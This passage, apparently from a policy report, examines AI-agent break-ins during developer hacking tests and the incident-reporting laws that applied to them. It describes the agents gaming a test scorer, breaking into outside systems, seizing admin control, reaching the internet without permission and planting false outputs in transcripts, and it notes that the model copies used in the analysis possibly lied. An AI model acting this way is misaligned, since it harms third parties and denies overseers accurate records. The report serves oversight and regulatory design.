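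| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First break-in | 11 July | April | 19 June |
| Developer knew its model was involved | 20 July | 24 July | By 12 August |
| Time before the developer knew | 9 days | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | Up to 54 days |
| Developer notified those affected | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| Time from discovery to notice | Same day | 3 days | At least 29 days |
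| Public learned of the developer's role | 21 July | 30 July | 24 September |

A reporting deadline can shorten only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. California's 15-day limit would have brought the Medicare report forward by about two weeks, to 27 August. It would not have affected the other cases, because both companies went public within a week of finding out.

### Which legal duties applied

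Mission Local reports that California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The act requires reports of four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

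KQED reads the last condition as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is more convincing, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment rather than to provoke an attack on another company. Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, and they conclude only that the law arguably didn't apply.

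Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Evidence that they had came out on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI made the connection. A developer with 15 days to report may therefore have to decide whether an incident involved deception before anyone has investigated it properly. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting conditional on information the report is meant to provide. They suggest broadening the duty to cover unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even if no harm results. If a full report would interfere with the response, a short notice could come first.

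Anthropic's breaches didn't trigger the California law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The New York and Illinois acts define critical safety incidents the same way, so they would have had the same gap even if New York's had already been in force. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. California's Attorney General has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

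The EU's reporting duty is broader. Developers must report incidents to the AI Office immediately, according to cash.ch, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. She is not reported to have given dates. It is less clear how the duty applies to a model that a company never releases. When OpenAI (2026) first described the attack, on 21 July, it called one of the models involved "pre-release". A week later it corrected this, saying the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

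Australia had no dedicated AI safety law. Ministers complained about OpenAI's delay and its choice of inbox, but the legal question they raised was whether the intrusion itself was an offence. A government taskforce is examining that question and whether existing law is adequate. The government also has to explain why its own systems failed to detect the breach, a failure Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

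### OpenAI's account and the outsiders' account

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examine the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1.2 million entries from an internal service that the agents had turned into a message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

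At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. To check the new set themselves, the investigators drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it.

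A regulator could use the same method whenever a company holds two separate records of the same events. An official would need help searching the transcripts, but could see that a message had no matching run without having to judge the hacking.

The outsiders also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. In July OpenAI had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks have this flaw. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. Some agents did look for solutions at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's first account was incomplete.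 The difference matters to regulators because a company can prevent the theft of answers by storing the answers more securely, but if models are trying to fool the scorer, officials have to ask whether any score from the test is reliable.

METR counted about 1,200 agents that used the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The internal research model accounted for roughly 95% of the attackers and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

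For anyone who relies on transcripts, the most worrying finding is that agents deliberately inserted false outputs into at least 96 of them, about 7% of the set. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary from Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of their effort went into fooling the scorer. Still, a regulator that requests transcripts should ask whether the model could have altered them, and whether a second copy was kept on a system the model couldn't access.

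### What the outsiders could not check

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the agents got into OpenAI's systems, and how well OpenAI investigated and responded.

The history of missed warnings therefore depends on OpenAI's own account. According to its technical report, around 26 May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of a shared service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some fixes and restarted its hacking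 tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It deserves credit for publishing them, but outsiders can't tell whether the list is complete. METR and Redwood hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was outside their remit. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI policy group, told Mission Local that METR and Redwood's report was good but included little about OpenAI's organisational failures. An ordinary investigator could help fill that gap, because an official doesn't need to understand the attack to ask who saw the alert on 27 June, what they wrote down and who decided to let the test continue.

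The investigators also faced technical limits. OpenAI had locked away the research model, so they couldn't query it or run it again. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of its systems to edit or delete entries. METR thought it unlikely that they had done so but couldn't rule it out.

The investigators also had too much material to read. They gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The copies produced well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. METR couldn't rule out that the copies had lied. A small regulator would be tempted to delegate its analysis in the same way, and it should at least have another company's model repeat part of the work.

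OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, apart from the redactions it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An authority with legal powers would have less need to worry about future invitations. But METR was inside OpenAI nine days after the company made the connection, and a formal investigation might have taken that long to agree on terms. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a similar review with METR, including access to all the transcripts.

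### The Commission's questions of 6 November

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. ECO reports that the Commission asked how many there had been, how many had happened in Europe and which models were involved.

Virkkunen said the Commission had seen the companies' incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies, not only these two, were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. She did not identify the cases. Mission Local mentions a possible example, the hijacking of a German website in May, which Reuters linked to OpenAI months later.

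The Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December and hasn't published them, so outsiders don't know whether it got the total it asked for.

Even an honest total would be hard to interpret. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in a year. One searches its records carefully and reports nine, while the other hardly looks and reports one. The second appears much safer, though it reported honestly what it knew. Before July, Anthropic could have truthfully told a regulator that it knew of no break-ins during its tests. The Commission should therefore ask how each company searched, which test runs it checked and when it last did so.

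### Making developers look

A duty to report covers only what the developer has detected, so the law also has to set requirements for record-keeping and detection. Anthropic says that monitoring its test logs live and checking internet access before the tests began would have helped expose the problem sooner. METR has called on companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder.

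Reading a random sample of transcripts works for checking a reported score, but it can easily miss break-ins, which can be extremely rare. Only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs contained one, so a sample of 59 would have had about a 0.25% chance of including any of them. A regulator that reads a share f of the runs has roughly a (1 − f)^6 chance of missing all six. To get that chance below 5%, it would have to read about 39% of the runs, or some 55,000 transcripts. The developer therefore has to search every run with software and have people examine whatever the software flags.

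A regulator without technical staff could require five things:

- The developer keeps the transcripts and network records of its tests for a fixed period, in a place the tested model can't reach.
- It searches them at set intervals and reports the date, method and coverage of each search, even when it finds nothing.
- It logs every serious alert, with the time, the people who examined it, their decision and their reasons.
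- The reporting deadline runs from the first credible sign of a break-in, whichever employee sees it.
- Someone plants harmless fake incidents in the records to measure how many the developer finds.

The rule on deadlines would have mattered at OpenAI. Its on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June, but the company says the board's significance still wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. A deadline that starts when the company "discovers" an incident leaves room to argue about whose knowledge counts.

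Planted incidents would let officials estimate how often a developer detects real ones. If a developer finds 12 of 20 planted incidents, its estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. An official could then assume that the developer had missed some real incidents too. The estimate would be too high if the fakes were easier to find than real break-ins, so an outside evaluator should design them.

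These requirements would cost money, especially for a company with billions of runs. A regulator could limit the strictest ones to tests of hacking ability and to agents that might reach the internet. A rule limited to hacking tests would not have covered the Medicare agent, which was only researching health spending.

Companies may also search less thoroughly for problems if every discovery brings a fine. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that they aren't punished for finding them. Penalising a company for failing to search, rather than for what it finds, would also help.

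The authority also has to be ready to receive a report. The responsible Australian minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted that OpenAI's warning went to an inbox that staff checked once a day and that also received hoaxes. A named contact with a phone number, and a rule on whom that person must tell, could have saved several of the nine days.
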